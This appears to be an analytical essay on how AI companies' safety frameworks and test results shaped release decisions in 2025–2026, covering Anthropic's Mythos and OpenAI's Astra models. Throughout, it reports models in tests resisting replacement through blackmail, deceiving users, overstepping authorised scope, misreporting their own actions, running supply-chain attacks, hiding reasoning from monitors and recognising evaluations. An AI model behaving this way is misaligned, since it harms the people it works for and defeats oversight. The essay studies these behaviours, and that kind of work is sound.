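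No finite set of tests can show that the chance is zero, so a policy that uses the phrase "cannot rule out" needs a number, or at least some description of how small a chance the company will ignore. Without one, two companies with the same written policy could apply the phrase at very different thresholds, such as a 30% chance and a 1% chance.

Another difficulty with the cautious rule is that more and more models fall into the uncertain region as they improve. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It responded by doing some of the work that reaching the threshold would have required. It wrote a report on the risk that the model might sabotage Anthropic's work, and had committed to doing the same for every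 future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This approach is useful when the extra work is fairly easy. It would be harder to apply to a measure such as halting development, where acting as a precaution is almost as burdensome as acting for good reason.

OpenAI has a more precise version of the cautious rule for alarms during training, with a deadline and a default action. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

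The response has been slower than that at least once. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that the shutdown came two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

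### Safety cases and limits for safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is meant to explain what follows from the test scores, which a list of scores alone leaves the reader to work out. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long used something similar.

For the imagined hacking model, the main claim might be that releasing it to vetted security professionals would not noticeably increase serious attacks on hospitals. That claim would depend on several smaller ones, for example that the vetting keeps criminals out, that thieves cannot copy the model, and that monitors would notice a stolen account. Each of these needs its own evidence. If the only evidence for the vetting is that nobody has complained about it, a reviewer can see where the argument is weak. The format also changes the default, since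 a company that cannot complete the argument has not shown that it should release the model.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, applies the idea earlier in development than most. The company thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading-edge run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, and doubts they can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. Nobody yet knows what every part of a large AI model is for, in the way that engineers know this about an aircraft.

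Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have worked on the narrower problem of how strong a safeguard has to be. They advise developers to state what the safeguards must achieve before gathering evidence that they work. Otherwise a company can find that a jailbreak takes an expert ten hours and then declare ten hours to be enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, including some from the institute, shows how to connect such a figure to a decision. Testers measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and a mathematical model of uplift converts this into an estimate of how much misuse the safeguards would prevent.

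Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year would try a certain kind of attack, and that unrestricted help from the model would raise their success rate from 1% to 5%. That would mean 40 extra successful attacks a year. If the safeguards take 100 hours to defeat and only one attacker in 20 would persist that long, the number falls to 2. A company that had set its limit at 5 could release the model.

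Then someone discovers a jailbreak that takes 10 hours, and half of the attackers are willing to spend that long. The estimate rises to 20, well over the limit, and the company has to fix the weakness or restrict access. The finding leads directly to action because the company chose the limit beforehand.

The weak point is the estimate of how many attackers would give up. Testers can time their own experts, but they have little evidence about how patient criminals are, and a small group of very persistent attackers might cause most of the harm. Writing the assumption down lets critics challenge it directly, though it may still be wrong.

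### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks with established practice in other dangerous industries. It used 65 criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and how they assign responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion would have scored only 52%.

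These scores are for written policies, and a company might do more or less than it has written down. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's three-stage procedure. A low score depends partly on the standard used for comparison, since AI developers have had only a few years to write such policies and nuclear engineers have had decades.

Even so, the most common gaps are the ones the imagined result exposed. Companies generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate or specify what level of ability would make them pause development. They also lacked systematic ways of looking for dangers they had not already thought of. OpenAI's rule for Critical models does include a halt, but the company decides when a model has reached that level and which safeguards are good enough to end the halt.

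## When has a dangerous capability changed a company's plans?

The clearest cases of a capability result changing what a company did involve three models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 behind stronger protections than it had given any earlier model. In April 2026, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026, then released the model in September with its strongest hacking functions restricted.

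### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 protections

In 2025, Anthropic's policy sorted protections into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All of its models before Claude Opus 4 had run under ASL-2. Anthropic trained them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and guarded their weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 protections had to withstand much more sophisticated attackers, though not governments.

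According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had to apply the higher level of protection if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below one.

Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 protections, but it thought that a model in the near future might. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it prepared the protections in advance and launched Opus 4 under them without having determined whether the model's abilities required them. In February 2026, Anthropic said that biology was particularly difficult to assess because its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low.

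Anthropic aimed its new measures against misuse narrowly at sustained help with making a weapon from start to finish. It did not try to block isolated facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Besides using classifiers, it paid outsiders through a bug bounty to find jailbreaks that work across many requests. It protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access. It also began limiting how fast data could leave its secure systems. Because the weights make a very large file, this limit gives staff time to notice a theft.

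Anthropic never published a figure for what the protections cost. It expected the classifiers to add "only moderate compute overhead" and to block some harmless questions, and in 2026 it called the overall cost to the company reasonable. It reported no delay to the launch, and Opus 4 went on general sale. Anthropic also kept the option of removing the protections if further tests showed that the model didn't need them.

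Although Anthropic had started preparing one model earlier, the result still seems to have affected its decisions. Anthropic launched the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 but left it under ASL-2, according to the system card for the pair. If Anthropic had simply decided to raise its protections across the board, it would have treated the two models alike. The tests probably influenced when the protections took effect, and for which model, more than whether Anthropic would build them.

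### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic changed its plans for Mythos Preview before the model was publicly known. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company was worried enough to set aside 24 hours, for the first time, to check a model's behaviour before staff could use it widely. Internal use began on 24 February.

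Anthropic's standard hacking tests were of little use by then. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the challenges Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, in each of 10 attempts. Testers turned to real software, giving the model crashes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser and asking it to turn them into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had managed this twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic made the task into a formal test, Opus 4.6 could exploit only one of the bugs, and unreliably, while Mythos Preview exploited four. The test left out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox that is meant to contain an attack, so an attack that worked in the test would not have been enough to take over a user's computer.

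The model's discovery of new flaws mattered more. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The model found nearly all of these vulnerabilities without human guidance.

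On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for security work. Anthropic monitored for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, because a trusted defender may have good reason to write an attack.

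No written threshold required this decision, which Anthropic says in a footnote "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The system card assesses four dangers under that policy: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models, and the automation of research. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risk from these four remained low. Hacking is not among them, and the system card covers it in a separate chapter.

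People disagree about how to interpret the footnote. One charge is that the policy failed to control the release. In *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter offers a more charitable reading, in which the model posed a specific danger that Anthropic handled with a limited release, but was not too powerful in the general way the policy was written to catch. Both readings can be right, because Anthropic acted on the result but its policy did not require it to.

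Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It also gave up the revenue from selling the model to everyone, which was probably a larger sum, though the company has not given a figure.

The restriction on models of this kind did not last long. Anthropic wrote in a later update, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, that wider release depended on safeguards that, as far as it knew, no AI developer had yet built. It released a safer version of Mythos in June 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. By October, Anthropic was offering security professionals three levels of access to its most capable models.

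*Claude Mythos*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, compares Anthropic's decision with OpenAI's in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, a language model that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI acted on a general worry about how fluent machine-written text might be used, whereas Anthropic could point to specific attacks on specific software. The difference shows that a capability evaluation could contribute much more to a release decision by 2026 than it could in 2019.

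### Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It had concluded this the night before, based on tests and expert assessments from the previous few days. OpenAI had rated no earlier model above High.

OpenAI immediately tightened security for work with Astra, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and encryption of the weights. At the same time, it paused any internal activity with the model that didn't yet meet these requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, with the ability to interrupt risky activity. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration that it planned to delay the release.

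OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. The table compares Astra's scores with those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: build attacks from 41 known flaws in a browser component | 100% | 78.5% |
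| The same kind of test, with flaws published in June–August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym: build attacks from 869 known flaws in varied software | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench: work out what a program does without its source code, in one attempt | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| FrontierCyber: find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is less impressive than it looks. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different published flaw. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen many of the test's flaws in training, so it built the second test from 20 recent ones. Astra's score fell to 39%, but its relative lead over the older model was much larger than on ExploitBench. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

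These scores can't settle whether a model is Critical, which depends on whether it can attack many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI's security experts therefore had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra worked with up to 64 subagents, helper agents that take on parts of a job. After 29 hours it had broken out of the browser's protections, but the experts then realised that this version lacked some of the defences in the public one. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, and it did so in another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

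This is strong evidence, but two targets may not count as "many". Irregular, the outside security firm that ran FrontierCyber, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in FrontierCyber. Irregular may have defined "hardened" more strictly or given the model less time. OpenAI could have used these results to justify rating Astra only High, but it chose the stricter rating.

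### What OpenAI changed before release

A Critical rating meant that OpenAI needed better protection against misuse. One measure of that protection was how often the model refused forbidden hacking requests written to get round its training. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage over OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI had instructed other AI models to write requests that would defeat those earlier models, so they were bound to do badly. Half of the requests came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had learned to recognise them. The test also ran without the filters and monitors that customers would face. It therefore measures one layer of protection against unusually difficult requests, and does not show how often a criminal would succeed with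 the released product.

Further tests covered the layers together. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks that would unlock forbidden help without making the model much less capable, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search did find new ways to get help with writing attacks, which the company then worked to block. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on the internal Safeguards Report, and the company's leadership decided the protections were good enough for a public launch.

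OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and to paying users over the following days. The public version could review code and fix flaws, but it would refuse to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a working attack that demonstrates a flaw. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of such tasks. With Daybreak Blue, the access programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. The standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol had completed 5%, so a similar restriction was already in place. The bigger changes were that the refusals would be harder to get round and that OpenAI would monitor the model for unauthorised actions.

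OpenAI's treatment of two smaller models suggests that the rating made a difference. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September. OpenAI rated both High for hacking and gave them the safeguards it had already built for the GPT-5.6 generation.

It is less clear whether OpenAI did everything that its framework required. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework required a halt for Critical models, but OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. Some training and testing continued under the new controls in August, when the company still considered the rating only possible. By the time it confirmed the rating, it had also concluded that its safeguards were sufficient, so it no longer had a reason to halt. This fits the aim of the rule, but OpenAI controlled the timing of both findings, and an outsider cannot tell whether it would have confirmed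 the rating earlier if the safeguards had been further from ready.

### The test result and the security incident

The main cause of OpenAI's best-known pause in 2026 was an incident in July, when agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but the Astra result came within weeks of the incident, and reports often treated OpenAI's responses to the two as one. OpenAI's own accounts make it possible to roughly separate them.

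| What OpenAI did | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Paused research jobs that could run code or reach the internet | Incident |
| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release | Incident |
| Held back its largest planned training run until 28 August | Probably both |
| Paused Astra work that did not meet the strictest security requirements | Test result |
| Extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, beyond training and testing | Test result |
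| Strengthened protections against hacking misuse before release | Mainly the test result |

The cause of the two-week pause is the hardest to establish. On 18 August, OpenAI introduced the pause by describing both the incident and the Astra finding, and it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In September, it said more directly that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its systems. Axios' reporting supports that version. Earlier in the week of the Astra announcement, a member of OpenAI's technical staff had already said at a security conference that the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security.

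So the Astra result should not get credit for the two-week pause, but it had a large effect on how OpenAI handled Astra. The incident probably made that response faster and stricter, because OpenAI had already begun moving work into more secure environments and had just seen what its agents could do.

The costs are just as hard to separate, because OpenAI attributes "great cost and delays to frontier research" to the security work as a whole. It estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing needed to run it, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. OpenAI has not published its original planned release date for Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was.

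### Conditions that made action more likely

A threshold written in advance seems to help a company move quickly. OpenAI announced its first measures within a day of concluding that Astra might be Critical. Staff still had to judge the evidence, but they didn't have to first debate whether a model that could attack well-defended systems was a problem. Outsiders can also check the company's conduct against a written threshold. A company can still act without one, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview.

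What a company does while it is unsure also matters. Anthropic's rule explicitly required it to act in that situation with Opus 4, and OpenAI chose to do the same with Astra. If OpenAI had waited for the confirmed rating, people inside the company could have kept using Astra under the weaker controls for another 25 days. There was less doubt about Mythos Preview because it had already found the flaws.

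The most important condition may be whether the company has a safeguard it can afford. Anthropic could keep Opus 4 on general sale because its classifiers worked at moderate cost. It had no adequate filter against hacking for Mythos Preview, so it had to limit access, which is much more expensive for a company that wants to sell its product. A safer version followed within about two months.

This condition will probably become harder to meet. A study by the research organisation RAND, which Anthropic cites, concluded that protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic gave the difficulty of such measures as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026, before it had reached the levels that might require them. The success of the ASL-3 protections is therefore weak evidence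 that a company would keep a promise if doing so meant an indefinite halt.

Someone also needs the authority to disrupt the company's plans. At OpenAI, the same leaders who accepted the safeguards for Astra could pause training and restrict the product.

Publicity may have made the decisions harder to reverse. Once OpenAI had announced that Astra might be Critical, it could hardly release the model without explaining what had changed. Announcing that a model is too dangerous for ordinary release can also help a company commercially, because it advertises how capable the model is. These cases make the effect of publicity hard to judge, since the companies announced all three decisions.

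None of these results led a company to abandon a line of models. Anthropic did not plan a general release of Mythos Preview, but it soon sold successors with stronger safeguards. OpenAI's delay lasted weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that both companies were staggering or slowing some releases and that OpenAI had paused some work, but that neither was stopping.

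Three cases from two companies cannot show how often a dangerous result changes a plan. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which had good reason to publicise decisions that made them look responsible. A developer that saw similar results and kept its plans would have had much less reason to report them.

Two of the three cases also concern hacking, where companies may be unusually likely to act on test results. A working attack on a browser is easy to understand and difficult to dismiss. A delay is also clearly useful, because software makers can repair the flaws before more people get access to the model. With biological weapons, testers cannot safely demonstrate the whole harm, and a few months' delay would not fix the underlying vulnerability as it can with software.

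## When has bad behaviour in tests held back a model?

In the spring of 2025, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 deceived people so readily in tests that an outside evaluator advised against using it at all. This problem was separate from the model's abilities in biology, which led Anthropic to switch on ASL-3 protections. Alignment evaluations have affected several release decisions since then, most clearly in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved a model shortly before its planned launch.

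### Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, put an early version of Anthropic's Opus 4 in scenarios where it had a strong goal and an opportunity to pursue it dishonestly. Apollo found that it worked against its developers much more actively than earlier models had. In some runs it tried to write self-spreading malicious code, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, either publicly or internally.

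Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card. Its staff had seen similar behaviour and attributed much of it to a broader problem, which was that early versions followed harmful instructions far too readily. Anthropic had accidentally left out a set of training data meant to prevent this. After training the model further, Anthropic judged that the final version had much less of the problem, although it might still be somewhat more prone to sabotage than previous models. It based that judgement on its own scenarios, which were similar but not identical to Apollo's. It released the final version on 22 May 2025.

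Apollo's advice therefore applied to a version that Anthropic never sold. It is unclear how much difference the advice made, because Anthropic already knew about the fault and would probably have fixed it anyway.

The final version also did badly in one of Anthropic's own tests. The model, working at a fictional company, learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails implied that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced, and did not treat the result as a reason to hold back the release.

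A few weeks before that release, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too easily. OpenAI later wrote that it had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

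OpenAI explained the decision in a post on 2 May. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's launch tests measured it. OpenAI launched the update because of the good results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

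OpenAI then changed its launch rules, promising to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them precisely and users liked the model. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to give more weight to what testers notice when they use a model. The new rule applied to flattery and also to the far more severe risks that safety frameworks cover.

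### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Astra was the successor to a model OpenAI had launched 25 days earlier. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that people expected Astra to power ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, so the decision affected the company's main products.

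Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports Jain as saying that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond the original request without checking back. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) adds that the model failed to tell people what it had or had not done.

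These two faults are worse together. If an agent exceeds its instructions but reports this honestly, its user can undo the damage, whereas a false report may keep the user from ever finding out.

Jain also explained why OpenAI could not simply fix the problem with more training. Kobie quotes her as saying that developers have to find "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness". An agent must keep trying after an error message to be useful, but one that has learned to do so may also try to get around restrictions meant to stop it.

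It is less clear which standard the model failed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds but no limit on how often a model may deceive its users. OpenAI had raised its alignment thresholds after the Hugging Face incident in July. While working on Astra, it introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations, which a model must pass before staff can use it widely. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe internally as well as at release. But she explained the result by comparing the model with its predecessor, and did not cite a published limit it had exceeded.

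The decision fits the promise that OpenAI made after the GPT-4o episode, and it is the strongest public example of an alignment evaluation stopping a release. But it applied to only one version, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

OpenAI confirmed the decision only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. Companies may have shelved other models for similar reasons without the public finding out, so the public record could understate how often this happens.

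### Why OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

The predecessor in Jain's comparison was GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI rated Critical for hacking. When OpenAI announced the release, it called Astra its best-aligned model to date. Most of the evidence for this came from comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the most striking was a test OpenAI designed after the Hugging Face incident.

For this test, OpenAI took some of the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the set of hacking problems that its agents had been working on when they broke into Hugging Face. In each task, a model had to retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of text that proves an attack has worked. OpenAI planted another copy of the flag in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. This decoy, or honeypot, was easier to break into than the real target, so a model that kept failing at its assigned task would have an incentive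 to cheat.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra attacked them in none. Astra solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of cases, so it usually failed without cheating. Both models ran without the production safeguards that would normally block such attacks.

The table gives results from this and other tests in OpenAI's system card. In the first four rows, the models ran at maximum reasoning effort, except for the message board, where OpenAI does not specify the setting.

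| Test | Bad behaviour counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys in very hard hacking tasks | Attacks a decoy | 55.4% | 0% |
| An automatic reviewer blocks a command | Retries it or gets round the block | 5% | 0% |
| Other warnings and barriers at work | Looks for a way round | 64% | 19% |
| A message board with improper instructions | Follows the instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Simulated office work, with rules on asking for approval | Causes an unintended outcome, such as a data leak | 8.0% | 3.0% |
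| Replays of real coding tasks | Does something a user would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI wrote the tests involving the automatic reviewer and the other barriers after it finished training Astra, so Astra could not have learned the answers to those tests. The decoy test used only two kinds of planted service, and OpenAI warned that a result of zero did not show that the model would respect every boundary in real use.

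The replays came closest to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had each model continue from the same point, and used an AI monitor to look for bad behaviour. Astra received 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a gap too large to be explained by chance. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Without asking permission, Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

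### Harder to monitor

OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Models like Astra write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second model can check this text for signs of bad intentions. Monitorability is how well such a monitor can tell what a model is really doing.

Astra tends to write shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and to leave out more of the evidence a monitor needs. It also has much more control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while obeying an arbitrary rule about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra obeyed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. The rules were harmless, but a model with this much control could in principle keep incriminating thoughts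 out of its reasoning.

In tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it, and the model sometimes evaded the company's monitors. A very sensitive monitor with access to both the model's actions and its reasoning caught nearly all attempts. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that require long reasoning should remain easier to monitor.

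OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports both the better behaviour and the weaker monitoring. The company released Astra because it considered the model's alignment the main protection and monitoring an additional one.

This reasoning is flawed because the two kinds of evidence are not independent. In the replays of coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor identified bad behaviour by judging the chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, the monitor may raise fewer flags even if the model behaves no better. The decoy test avoids this problem because an attack on a decoy is visible in the model's actions. The improvement there is probably real, at least under those conditions, but the halving of serious flags in the replays is weaker evidence of better behaviour than it looks.

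OpenAI says it will not accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. It does not say in the system card where that limit is.

### The UK government's result

Before Astra's release, AISI tested whether the model would repeat the kind of behaviour seen in recent incidents, and the results were much less reassuring. One of those incidents was AISI's own, in July, in which it counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

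In the new test, Astra had to solve a difficult hacking challenge after earlier attempts had failed. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra could see or interact with, so it could not reach any real system. AISI ran the test with Astra's hacking classifiers switched off (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

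In tests, Astra sometimes attacked the software supply chain by planting malicious code in a program that other people rely on. It invented identities to deceive developers, and in some runs it first made useful contributions to a project to win their trust. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figure that most readers will have seen. OpenAI's system card reports a lower rate of 12% (60 of 499 runs) when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed. The two figures probably cover different scenarios or count different things, so neither means much without its test conditions.

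When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500 runs. That is a large improvement from changing a sentence or two, and a company could reasonably tell its customers to write clearer instructions. But people often give agents vague instructions, and the 2 remaining runs involved an attack that the new instructions had more clearly forbidden.

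AISI also found that Astra often asked for permission before acting. In 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and it sometimes recognised in its reasoning that the messages were automated.

OpenAI included AISI's findings in the system card and released the model.

### Why behaviour is harder to turn into a rule

GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse than Astra on OpenAI's decoy test, but AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Both tests gave a model a very hard hacking task and a chance to attack something it should have left alone. A release rule based on the decoy test would have favoured Astra over the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and one based on AISI's test would have done the opposite.

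A capability threshold largely avoids this difficulty, because one success under fair conditions shows that a model has the ability. A tendency is a pattern across situations, so the result depends on which situations the testers choose. Opus 4's 84% blackmail rate comes from a scenario that Anthropic built to leave the model almost no other way to avoid replacement, so it doesn't indicate how often the model would attempt blackmail in ordinary conversations.

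Even a rate from realistic work is hard to interpret. Astra's rate of serious flags in the coding replays was only 0.063%, but if a large company gave such an agent a hypothetical 100,000 tasks a day, that rate would produce about 63 serious flags a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agents can access and whether someone notices in time. Reading Slack messages with a borrowed key, for example, would do far more harm at some companies than at others.

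Developers also have few agreed limits on how often a model may behave badly. For hacking or biological weapons, they can start from a harm that nearly everyone wants to prevent and ask what ability it would require. It is much harder to say how many false reports per thousand tasks would make a model unfit for release. Zero is an obvious limit for the worst actions, but no finite test can show that a model meets it. For minor ones, such as retrying a blocked command, a model might reach zero only through the kind of laziness that Jain described.

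OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, shows how a company can decide against releasing a model without first settling how much bad behaviour is too much. It can refuse to release a model that behaves worse than the one it would replace. But the standard then depends on the older model. A badly behaved predecessor makes the test easy to pass, and a well-behaved one could block a model that behaves better than most already on sale. This may have happened to GPT-6.1 Astra, which behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra but not necessarily worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison also works only if the tests measure both models equally well, which is doubtful when one is better at noticing that it is being tested.

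### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, was already common in 2025. Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached about 92%.

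There is evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo trained the model o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered its reasoning, they found that believing this made covert actions less likely. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model noticing the tests.

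The problem had grown by the time Apollo tested Astra in 2026. At the same high reasoning effort, 41.1% of Astra's samples contained a statement that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's. At maximum effort, this rose to 50.6%. Astra's rate was only 9.6% in OpenAI's replays of coding tasks, which suggests that realistic material reduces the problem, but that was still more than three times the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

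These figures count only the cases where a model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. A model may suspect a test without mentioning it, which seems more likely with Astra because its reasoning leaves more out. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported the resulting worry that Astra might be pretending to behave well to pass the tests.

Some arithmetic shows how much a clean record can lose. Suppose testers run a scenario 1,000 times and the model never misbehaves. If every run counts, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3%. Now suppose the model recognised some runs as tests and would have behaved well in those whatever its real tendencies. The testers can learn only from the others:

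| Runs the model did not recognise as tests | Highest rate consistent with no failures (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 26% |

Losing half of the runs does little damage, but losing 99% of them makes the result nearly worthless, and the testers may not know how many they have lost. The problem could be worse than the table suggests, because a model may be most likely to recognise the scenarios that give it the strongest incentive to misbehave.

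A bad result also loses some of its meaning, though less than a good one does. A model that attacks a company in a simulation may have realised that no one could get hurt. AISI often saw Astra consider this possibility, and Astra sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, AISI's figures are much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world.

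AISI gave a good reason not to excuse bad behaviour because the model thought it was in a test. In earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, and then acted against real targets. A model that behaves badly whenever it thinks it is in a test is dangerous if it sometimes mistakes a real situation for a test. An attack in a simulation also proves that the model can produce the whole sequence of actions under some conditions, while a run without an attack doesn't prove that it never will.

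### When Apollo would not draw a conclusion

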